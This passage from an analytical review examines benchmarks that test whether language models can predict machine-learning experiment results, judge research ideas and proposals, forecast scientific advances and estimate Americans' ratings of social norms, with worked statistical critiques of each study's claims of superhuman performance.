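Ignoring the data lowers scores only slightly on the main benchmark, because the dataset rarely clearly reverses the result. Simple methods can also answer much of the benchmark correctly. Ren and colleagues described each question with 87 numbers, such as the learning rates and the amount of training, and fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the numbers with fixed weights. It scored 74.2%, higher than 14 of the 16 language models.

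The regression had learned from the answers to similar questions and the language models had not, so this is no sign that the models are bad at the task. It does mean that a high score requires little beyond weighing up a fixed list of features. Ren and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that the models' analytical reasoning still outperforms compact rules. The gap of about two points is too small to support this, and their own hand-built decision policy reached 78.2%, above every model. (They developed the policy on the benchmark itself, so its score may be flattering.)

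While practising on similar questions, Claude Opus 5 wrote down the rule that in short training runs, the optimizer that moves the parameters furthest without becoming unstable usually performs best. For example, with learning rate η and *T* steps, Adam can move each parameter by a total of about η*T*, while Adagrad, whose steps shrink over time, can move it by about 2η√*T*. With η = 0.001 and 1,024 steps, that is 1.02 for Adam and 0.064 for Adagrad. Answers that relied on this rule were right about 81% of the time, and a list of 20 such rules raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 67.6%.

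### Predicting how much an idea will help

A researcher deciding what to run next also wants to know how large the improvement will be. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict the size of the improvement as a number. They took eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset, and started each with a working solution of middling quality. Three language models then proposed and implemented 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Nineteen failed, leaving 269 usable.

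Bansal and colleagues gave five models the current code, its score, the idea and the code change, and asked them to predict the new score. To combine results across tasks, they divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, which means that predictions and outcomes shared about half of their variance. The R² was 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.18 for GLM-5.3 and 0.13 for Kimi K3.

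Opus 5.5's predictions explain about half the variance in outcomes, and Bansal and colleagues calculate from this that the idea it ranks highest would give about 70% of the gain of the best idea. If predictions and outcomes are both measured in standard deviations from their average and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, an idea with a prediction of *p* has an expected outcome of *r* × *p*. Among ten ideas, the highest prediction averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen idea has an expected outcome of 1.54*r*. The best of the ten outcomes also averages 1.54. The ratio is therefore *r*, the square root of R², and √0.49 = 0.70.

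The 70% figure depends on the set of ideas. This set mixed ideas meant to help with ideas meant to hurt, so its outcomes would vary more than those of an agent's own best proposals. If the outcomes varied half as much and the errors stayed the same size, R² would fall to about 0.19, and the chosen idea would give only 44% of the best idea's gain. Results also differed by task. For Opus 5.5, R² ranged from 0.39 for identifying dog breeds to 0.94 for detecting toxic comments, and Astra's fell to 0.02 for classifying leaves.

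Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated the size of the changes. When the actual change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. This doesn't mean the models are too cautious, because the largest changes are partly due to factors no one could foresee, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would underestimate them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49.

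We can use the slope of outcomes on predictions to check whether Opus 5.5's forecasts are too small. It equals R² divided by the slope of predictions on outcomes, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change was therefore about 0.8 standard deviations on average. The same calculation gives slopes between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models, so all five on average overestimated the effects they predicted.

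Bansal and colleagues report no human baseline, so their study can't show whether an R² of 0.49 is superhuman. They also ran each idea only once, so some of the unexplained half of the variance probably comes from random differences between training runs, which no forecaster could predict.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

If these predictions came from working through what happens in training, more time to reason should improve them. Ren and colleagues gave models the same 50 questions at different reasoning levels and found no consistent gain. They conclude that the models' knowledge of training is closer to a collection of practical tricks than to a science like mathematics, where longer reasoning helps. But Bansal and colleagues found that R² rose between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38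 for Astra. It hardly changed for the two weaker models.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Under the normal model above, the chance of picking the better of two random ideas is ½ + arcsin(√R²)/π, so an increase in R² from 0.35 to 0.49 raises it from about 70% to 75%. A test with 50 questions could easily miss a five-point gain, and Ren and colleagues say they can't detect differences below about seven points. Bansal and colleagues' gains are uncertain too, since only Astra's was clearly above zero. Their models also had a whole working program to reason about. Longer reasoning probably helps the strongest models a little.

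Information about similar experiments may help models predict results more than the ability to run their own analysis code. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20% of real training runs and had them predict the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions did not improve when it could write and run analysis code over up to twenty turns. Adding the complete records of three related runs to its prompt cut its error by 39%.

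### Choosing between research ideas

The questions so far concern changes to a single program. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested predictions about whole research ideas. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and the test-taker predicts which did better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs of methods and let it look up earlier papers. On 1,585 pairs that each included a newer method, this system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for the unmodified GPT-4.1 with the same access to papers.

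Wen and colleagues describe the unmodified models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked it wrong if the answer changed. Random guessing would score 25% on this test. If GPT-4.1 changed its answer on a fifth of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean it was right on 65% of the others. The model may have had some skill that the order of the ideas obscured.

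Twenty-five researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each pair and about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher on each topic after scoring the judgements, and those researchers together got 27 pairs right (60.0%).

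The sample is small here too. The 95% intervals are about 50% to 77% for the system and 35% to 63% for the majority vote, so the advantage that Wen and colleagues call large could be mostly chance. The system got two more pairs right than the best researchers did, although picking the best researchers after seeing the results overstates their skill. The system also had 6,000 practice pairs with answers, and the researchers had no equivalent. This much clear feedback should help, according to Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, and few researchers ever get it.

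A method that loses to its baseline is less likely to be published, so a system could predict results by learning to recognise which method a paper is promoting. Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts and found, for example, that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won. They also tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right (63.6%).

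Accuracy on the unpublished ideas, about 64%, is 13 points below the 77% on published pairs, but the interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes both chance and the original 77%. The unpublished ideas were also all new ways of prompting a model, so the drop may have nothing to do with publication. A larger test would take a lot of work, since implementing each idea took researchers about 103 hours on average.

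### Choosing experiments over a whole project

In practice, researchers choose many experiments in turn and learn from each result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight realistic AI research tasks that they kept secret. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best expert attempt on each task was the human baseline.

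Jaffe and Sherburn score models by a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best experts. This is better evidence of superhuman judgement than the ArchitectureIQ scores, because the baseline is stronger and the model and the experts did the same tasks.

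The tasks still favoured a model, because they gave quick feedback and a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two other models on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to be sure of this. The experts were also better at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human runs, they first measured how much results varied when an experiment was repeated, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

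A model can make good choices over a project without making very accurate predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much error is unavoidable. They compared the models with a baseline that repeats the previous score. The best models closed only about half of the gap between the baseline's error and the unavoidable error. Imperfect predictions can still save time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model rank candidate solutions before a research agent ran them, and the agent took roughly 15 hours to reach the result it usually reached in 24.

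### Intuition or recall

Predictions that rely on known regularities can still be intuition, since the nurses Kahneman and Klein describe also relied on patterns from earlier cases. Remembering the result of a particular experiment is different, because it would not help predict the result of a new one.

ArchitectureIQ's artificial data rule out that kind of memory, but the Kaggle competitions are old and public, so a model's training data may include accounts of what worked. One of Opus 5.5's best predictions concerned a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. The proposed change was to add a column showing whether the giver's name was known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted that the change would do harm. Opus 5.5's prediction may have come from memory of the competition, or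 from the inference that a known giver implies a successful request.

Familiarity with a task can also help a forecaster who remembers no specific result. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a small model trained to predict the outcomes of such programs, and reports that statistics about each task are enough to predict many of the scores. A forecaster who knows roughly the usual scores on a task can therefore do fairly well without understanding the proposed change.

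The models failed the test with swapped datasets, which is harder because a general preference for certain recipes isn't enough to pass it. Zhao and colleagues report a success on a different kind of change. They trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the portion of training that the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 named the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the error measure by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

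The 36 pairs all test the same code change under different settings and seeds, so they are close to a single question repeated 36 times. The prediction of the effect's size is more impressive, since a rule such as "freezing parts of a network hurts" gives only the direction. Still, freezing is a familiar technique, and Zhao and colleagues note that the real difficulty will be with designs that nobody has run, where a forecast can't rely on past results.

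TasteVal offers little evidence about such designs. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them or in the experts' submissions.

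## Judging scientific results and research proposals in advance

ArchitectureIQ and the Kaggle study dealt with experiments that a computer can finish fairly quickly. A biologist may wait months for a result, and often nobody learns whether a rejected proposal would have worked. Scientists still have to decide which ideas to pursue, and many call the ability to decide well "taste". Some tests of taste in AI models compare predictions with later results. Where no result exists, test makers use researchers' opinions or journals' decisions as the answer key.

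### Predicting laboratory results

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists chose papers that first appeared after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data. For each paper they described the setup and the measurements, then wrote a question about the outcome. One description covers a compact device that produces a beam of cold rubidium atoms, and even gives the angle of its laser beams. The models could not search the web.

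About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, with three or four options. Another 28% require a number, which counts as correct if it falls within a range the specialist set. For the rest, the model describes the expected result in its own words, and a model judge marks the description against a rubric.

The models scored between 14% and 26%. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, scored about 20%. If each multiple-choice question has one right answer, guessing on those questions alone would earn 10% to 13% on the whole test, so the weakest models did little better than guessing.

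Sehwag and colleagues write that some models exceed human performance. The best model's lead of about six points is at the edge of what chance could produce with 405 questions, and picking the best of 15 models makes a lucky lead more likely. The human baseline also has a weakness, because although Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to questions by subfield, the listed specialisms of the people assigned to quantum and atomic physics include zoology. The evidence for superhuman accuracy is therefore weak, although models newer than the strongest ones in the study (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) may do better.

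General ability poorly predicted performance on this test. Models' scores correlated at only 0.46 with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so one score accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the other.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts and the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. Their overall accuracy was 20%, so they can have given the highest rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Their stated confidence was no more informative, and they often reported high confidence in wrong answers.

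The models did better on questions that experts had rated as predictable, but they couldn't identify which questions would be easier for them.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has six open questions, each with five options to try, but can run only two trials. Two judges make the same pick on each question, and two of the six picks are right. The judges differ only in how confident they are.

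| Invented question | Is the pick right? | Judge A's confidence | Judge B's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which catalyst gives the most product? | Yes | 80% | 70% |
| Which coating survives salt water? | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Which bait attracts the beetles? | No | 20% | 70% |
| Which gene slows the tumour? | No | 10% | 70% |
| Which light makes seedlings grow fastest? | No | 10% | 70% |
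| Which diet changes how mice sleep? | No | 10% | 70% |

Both judges have an accuracy of 33%. Judge A is well calibrated, with confidences that add up to 2, the number of correct picks. If the laboratory tries A's two most confident picks, it can expect 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 successes. Judge B gives the laboratory no reason to prefer one pick over another, so it has to choose two at random and can expect 2 × 2/6 = 0.67 successes.

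To be useful, a judge's confidence has to be higher for its right picks than for its wrong ones, as well as matching its accuracy overall. Making B less confident in every pick would therefore not help. If B reported 33% each time, its confidence would match its accuracy, but the laboratory would still be choosing at random. A laboratory that mainly wants to learn something could instead run the experiments whose results A is least sure of.

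Good intuition therefore includes knowing when to rely on it. The feasibility rating is close to Kahneman and Klein's condition of valid cues, because it concerns whether a result can be worked out from what is already known. On SciPredict, the experts could judge this but the models could not, which is a stronger objection to claims of superhuman scientific taste than the small differences in accuracy.

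### Forecasting discoveries

Models are sometimes better calibrated than this. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUSP, a benchmark of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, which technical approach would achieve it, and when it would become public. They also had to propose approaches of their own.

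GPT-5.4 did best at identifying the approach. On advances from after the end of its training data, it picked the right option out of four 79.2% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was only about three percentage points. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, it was right 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. All six models were badly calibrated on those questions, with average gaps of 16 to 31 points.

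The high score on approaches depends on having options to choose from. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approaches, they scored 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what the scientists had done. Sehwag and colleagues saw a similar drop when they removed the options from their multiple-choice questions. Researchers planning a project rarely have a list of four approaches that is sure to include the right one, so the 79.2% score probably overstates how much GPT-5.4 would help them.

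Wu and colleagues conclude that models are near chance at judging whether an advance will happen, and that models predict dates that are too late. The way Wu and colleagues chose the advances makes both conclusions doubtful. One question was whether anyone would show by December 2025 that a certain type of opioid drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then, which is a sensible forecast for most findings this specific. The right answer was yes because Wu and colleagues had based the question on a paper that reported the finding.

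The date predictions have the same problem. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for the opioid result, almost four years too late, and its predictions were 9.5 months late on average. But CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. It leaves out discoveries that took longer or never happened, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually be late on the ones it includes.

Caution doesn't explain all the errors, because GPT-5.4 also answered yes to an altered, false version of the opioid claim. A fairer test would use questions that researchers chose before anyone knew the answers. Wu and colleagues have begun collecting such questions in what they call a time capsule.

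They also compared a model with people on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background documents. People were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the questions about approaches, while the model scored 52.5% and 40%. The documents evidently contained enough information to beat chance. But the comparison can't show whether people are still better than current models, because the model was GPT-4o, which scored 26 points below GPT-5.4 on approaches in the full benchmark. The people also answered after the advances had happened and may have half-remembered some, although they were told to skip any they recognised.

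### Findings that contradict expectations

A judge who always predicts the expected result can be right most of the time and still miss the most important discoveries. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies. Some of the findings contradict what most people would expect. For example, when day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

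He reports that asking models to reason step by step helps less when a finding is counter-intuitive. On questions about whether a policy increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points for expected findings and 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. But accuracy averaged over all the prompts He tried was about the same for both, at 68.2% and 69%. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% on the counter-intuitive findings and GPT-4.1 only 43.2%, so the difficulty seems to depend heavily on the model. Only eight counter-intuitive findings had this question format, so a single hard one, such as the day-care fines (39%), can noticeably lower the average.

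The study doesn't test foresight, because the findings date from 1990 to 2020 and He chose ones prominent enough to be in the training data. He argues that the models weren't simply recalling the answers, since they did no better on the most cited studies, but this is weak evidence because all 40 studies are well known. More worryingly, the models were easier to sway than a scientist with good taste should be. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on the eight counter-intuitive findings was 41.6%, down from 70% with a plain question.

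GPT-5.2's score counts against the idea that models can only repeat conventional wisdom, but it isn't evidence of superhuman taste, because He reports no human baseline and the answers were already public. A better test would use surprising findings published after the models were trained. SciPredict could provide such a test if experts marked which of its results had surprised them.

### Choosing between research proposals

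Most research proposals never become projects, and nobody can wait for the outcome of every one that does, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses researchers' preferences as the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test had not thought of. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

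Four researchers first independently scored the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so a rise in agreement could not come from one partner persuading the other.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with the other pair on 53% of the comparisons, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It rose only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Agreement was higher still when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that met both conditions after discussion and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other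 researchers agree with the key 77% of the time. (On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.)

The 77% agreement rate covers only the comparisons selected by the filters, on which a researcher had a clear view, so it does not measure how often researchers agree about proposals in general. Transcripts of the discussions show why they disagree. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, they made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could settle. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, which an experiment could not settle.

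Models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so most of the models may have done no better than guessing. Fable 5 scored 17 points below the researchers, and that gap is probably too large to be chance, although this is less certain because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

Part of the shortfall comes from models not following the instructions. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, or about 51 pairs. It got roughly 55 pairs right in total, so it was correct on only about four of the 18 pairs in which the proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models often preferred the proposal that answered the question better, though they were told to ignore this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

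The choice of proposals may also have put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had already cut 80 proposals per question to three, based partly on its own ratings. This probably removed many of the quality differences that a model could easily detect, while leaving differences that only people noticed.

Even a very high score on TASTE would not show that a model chooses better research than people do. Nobody carried out the proposals, and the ten researchers came from two organisations in one small field, so they may share its fashions. One of them supplied the answer key for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model could raise its score a lot by learning that person's preferences. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier judgements, the models often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that scored 90% would be better than a colleague at predicting what a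 confident researcher thinks. That would help with feedback on drafts, but the researcher could still be wrong about which project would succeed.

Current models are well short of 90%, although they did much better on TasteVal, where the tasks had a clear score to improve.

### Learning from journals' decisions

Other researchers have looked for a larger record of scientific judgement. TastyBench, a 2025 project that Baig and colleagues list among earlier attempts to measure research taste, used citations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, instead used the journal that published each article, because citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on a journal's prestige and an author's connections.

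Gong and colleagues sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They reduced each article to a short pitch with its research question and theoretical framing, leaving out the methods, the results and all names. They then fine-tuned several models on thousands of pitches from earlier articles to predict the journal's tier, and tested them on articles published after June 2025.

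In management research, the best fine-tuned model was right on 59.2% of 120 pitches, compared with 25% for guessing. Eleven models without fine-tuning averaged 31.1%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie. The fine-tuned model had only four billion parameters, so its advantage came from the examples it was trained on rather than from general capability. In psychology, the best fine-tuned model was right 85.5% of the time.

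The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. Across the eight fields, they averaged about 95% accuracy on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. Unlike the SciPredict experts' confidence, the editors' confidence did not track their accuracy at all. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this difference. Well-understood physical and biological processes give experts valid cues, while the line between a "strong" and a "fair" management journal is partly a convention, and editors get little clear feedback on where an idea belongs.

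The fine-tuned model's lead over people and untuned models looks less impressive when the task changes. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% at naming the tier, compared with 38.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best untuned model. At picking which of two pitches came from the higher tier, they scored 84.3% and 77.3%, and GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 76.0%. The untuned models could therefore rank ideas quite well. Much of their error in naming tiers came from misplacing the boundaries, and six of the eleven never used the lowest tier. The editors may have had the same difficulty, but Gong and colleagues report no human results for pairs. Editors also normally see the methods and results, and those in the study had no labelled pitches to practise on.

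Gong and colleagues argue that the models learned more than surface cues, because untuned models had probably been trained on text about these journals' prestige and still scored near chance. But a model may need thousands of examples to link particular topics and phrases to particular journals. Other results in the study suggest that the models learned a lot about particular journals. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on management averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, little better than an untuned Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles put far too many pitches in the top tier because standards had since risen.

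Some of this could still be judgement, since a good idea in economics may look different from a good idea in sociology, and editors presumably choose partly on merit. The fine-tuned models have learned to predict editors' choices, including any mistakes and prejudices. Gong and colleagues call a journal's tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that models trained on it may inherit a preference for incremental research. To find out whether the models also recognise good ideas, researchers could compare articles from the same journal and check whether the models' ratings predict something that editors did not decide, such as which findings hold up when other scientists repeat the study.

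## Predicting what Americans consider appropriate

Researchers' opinions and journals' decisions are only indirect measures of an idea's quality. Opinion is a much more direct measure of social norms, because whether it is acceptable to eat on a bus depends largely on what other people think. A survey is therefore a reasonable answer key for testing how well someone knows a society's norms, although it can't show whether those norms are good.

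Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, built such a test from a survey of 555 Americans. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average rating than any participant's own ratings were. Three newer models' predictions were closer than nearly all participants' ratings.

### How the comparison worked

The survey, from January 2023, combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. The behaviours include arguing, belching, reading and bringing a dog, and the situations include a church, a bus, a job interview and one's own room. Participants came from an online panel and were balanced by age, gender, education and political views. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Every scenario received about 40 ratings, and their average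 served as the correct answer for that scenario.

Unlike the participants, the models were asked to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated each scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. Strimling and colleagues asked each model five times and averaged its answers. A model's error was the average distance between its estimates and the survey averages, and a participant's error was calculated the same way from that person's own ratings.

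| Model | Mean error (points) | Participants beaten (%) | Participants beaten, estimates rounded (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

The last column rounds the models' estimates to whole numbers, because participants could give only whole numbers. Rounding made little difference. Some participants might have been given harder scenarios than others, so Strimling and colleagues also compared each person with each model on that person's own 50 scenarios. The results were very similar.

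GPT-5 had a larger mean error than GPT-4.5, even though its estimates correlated slightly better with the survey averages (an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.89). The two measures can rank models differently because R² depends only on how closely the estimates rise and fall with the averages. If a model rated every scenario one point too low, its R² would be perfect but its mean error would be one point.

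Strimling and colleagues conclude that a system can learn a great deal about social norms from language alone. The high R² supports this conclusion whether or not the models outperform people. But the conclusion needs some qualification because developers also train these models on human feedback. The survey also extends a design published in 1974, and Strimling and colleagues do not report checking whether the training data included ratings of similar scenarios.

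### The models' mistakes

GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The other three models were off by at most 1.1 points on that scenario, so the large error was specific to GPT-4.5.

Reading in church is a more revealing example. People rated it 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted even lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.5 points too low and GPT-5 was 1.6 points too high. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted the phrase as being absorbed in a book during the service, whereas participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. If so, the models may be able to predict how a congregation would react to someone reading a novel, but misjudged what the survey's participants would take the phrase to mean.

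All four models rated mumbling at the movies two to three points less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues point out that mumbling usually sounds rude, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to speak to the person next to you. All four also overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies, perhaps because films and novels often show it and rarely mention the people sitting behind the couple.

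On the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 did worst, the other models erred in the same direction in 24 of 30 cases. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Strimling and colleagues think these shared errors may mark the limits of what a system can learn from text.

Sampling error in the survey explains a small part of the correlation between the models' errors. Each survey average comes from only about 40 people, so it is off by about 0.32 points. If those 40 people rated a scenario too high, every model's prediction will seem too low. When the models' errors have a standard deviation of about 1, this effect produces a correlation of about 0.1 (0.32²). Most of the observed correlation therefore comes from something else, such as overlapping training data or phrases that models interpret differently from people. Whatever the cause, agreement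 between several models is weaker evidence than agreement between several independent informants, and averaging the models' predictions won't remove the errors they share.

### Giving a rating and predicting the average

The comparison with people has a more serious problem. Participants were only asked how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour, while the models predicted the average answer. Both were scored on how close they came to that average.

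*From Fallback to Frontline*, a paper on using models to estimate people's views, puts the distinction in symbols. Let Y_h(x) be person *h*'s own judgement of item *x*. The view of group *g* is then the average over its members:

f\*(x, g) = E[Y_h(x)], with *h* drawn at random from *g*.

A survey records how each person rates a behavior, while a model in this test estimates how Americans as a group rate it. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that people and models should be compared on how well they estimate the same thing, which requires asking people to estimate the group's rating too.

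Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison. They argue that a judgement of appropriateness is more a report of what the person thinks the shared norm is than a personal preference. Someone who rates belching at a job interview as inappropriate, whatever they personally think of belching, is describing a rule that other people also hold. On this view, a rating far from the average is a mistaken estimate of the norm. They also cite psychological research in which people try to infer others' attitudes when making social judgements.

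This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so for other scenarios. The standard error of each average indicates how much participants disagreed. With 40 ratings, a typical standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 = 2 points. By the same calculation, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.25 points on the scenario with the most agreement to about 3.4 on the one with the least.

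Suppose half of Americans think it is fine to bring a dog into a bar and rate it 8, while the other half object and rate it 2. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. A bartender who knows about this split will still answer 8 or 2 and be three points off. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, even though nobody gave that rating. The defence would have to count the bartender's answer as ignorance of the norm, but Americans in this example don't share a single norm.

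*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) also found disagreement within countries. People's judgements agreed less in same-country contexts than in those classed as close or far. Borah and colleagues take this as a sign that norms vary within cultures rather than following one fixed national norm.

The wording of the task also weakens the defence. Strimling and colleagues designed the models' prompt to present the task participants had done, and it describes people as having a "subjective 'impression' or 'feeling'" for what is appropriate. That wording invites a personal reaction. People also use rating scales differently. Someone who never goes above 7 will be far from the average on many harmless behaviours, even if they rank the scenarios in the same order as everyone else.

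### A worked example

A simple example shows how much the difference in task can matter. Suppose every participant knows the average rating of every scenario exactly but reports their own view, and these views are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 2. The model predicts the average less accurately than they could, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

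For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The expected error is therefore 1.6 points for a participant (σ = 2) and 0.8 for the model (σ = 1). Luck mostly evens out over 50 scenarios. A participant's absolute error on one scenario has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 2/π), or about 1.2 points, so their mean error over 50 scenarios has a standard deviation of only 1.2/√50, or about 0.17.

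To match the model, a participant would have to do (1.6 − 0.8)/0.17 = 4.7 standard deviations better than expected. Fewer than one person in 500,000 would manage this, so the model beats almost everyone, even though they all have better knowledge of the norms.

The example also shows that a model can beat every individual with fairly modest accuracy. The average of *n* ratings has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so the average of four people's ratings would be as accurate as the model in the example. By the same calculation, GPT-4.5's actual error of 0.68 is about what the average of five or six people's ratings would achieve, and the other three models match the average of three or four. That accuracy is still useful to a company that would otherwise ask a few colleagues whether a message sounds rude, but it is less dramatic than "the 100th percentile" suggests.

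Real participants differ from each other more than those in the example. About 22 of the 555 came closer to the average than Claude Sonnet 4's rounded estimates did, whereas we would expect none if everyone's ratings had scattered equally. We can't tell from their ratings whether these 22 people knew the norms unusually well or just had very conventional opinions.

### The missing comparison

The obvious control is a group of people who try to predict the average, with the same instructions as the models. Strimling and colleagues didn't include one but suggest it for future research. It would also test their defence that ratings are estimates of the shared norm. People's predictions should be about as far from the average as their ratings if that is true, and closer if ratings partly express personal views.

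In the worked example, the model's mean error is 0.8 in every row, so the result of this control depends only on how accurate people's predictions are.

| Standard deviation of people's prediction errors | People's mean error | Share of people the model beats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (no better than their ratings) | 1.6 | practically all |
| 1.4 | 1.1 | more than 99% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | half |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | about 1% |

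The second row shows that the model would still beat nearly everyone even if half of the variance in people's ratings came from personal views and habits with the scale. But the percentage of people it beats falls steeply after that, from more than 99% to about 1% as people's mean error falls from 1.1 to 0.64. The fall is so steep because the example gives everyone the same skill, so a small difference in average error becomes a large difference in rank. Real people vary more, so the fall would be more gradual.

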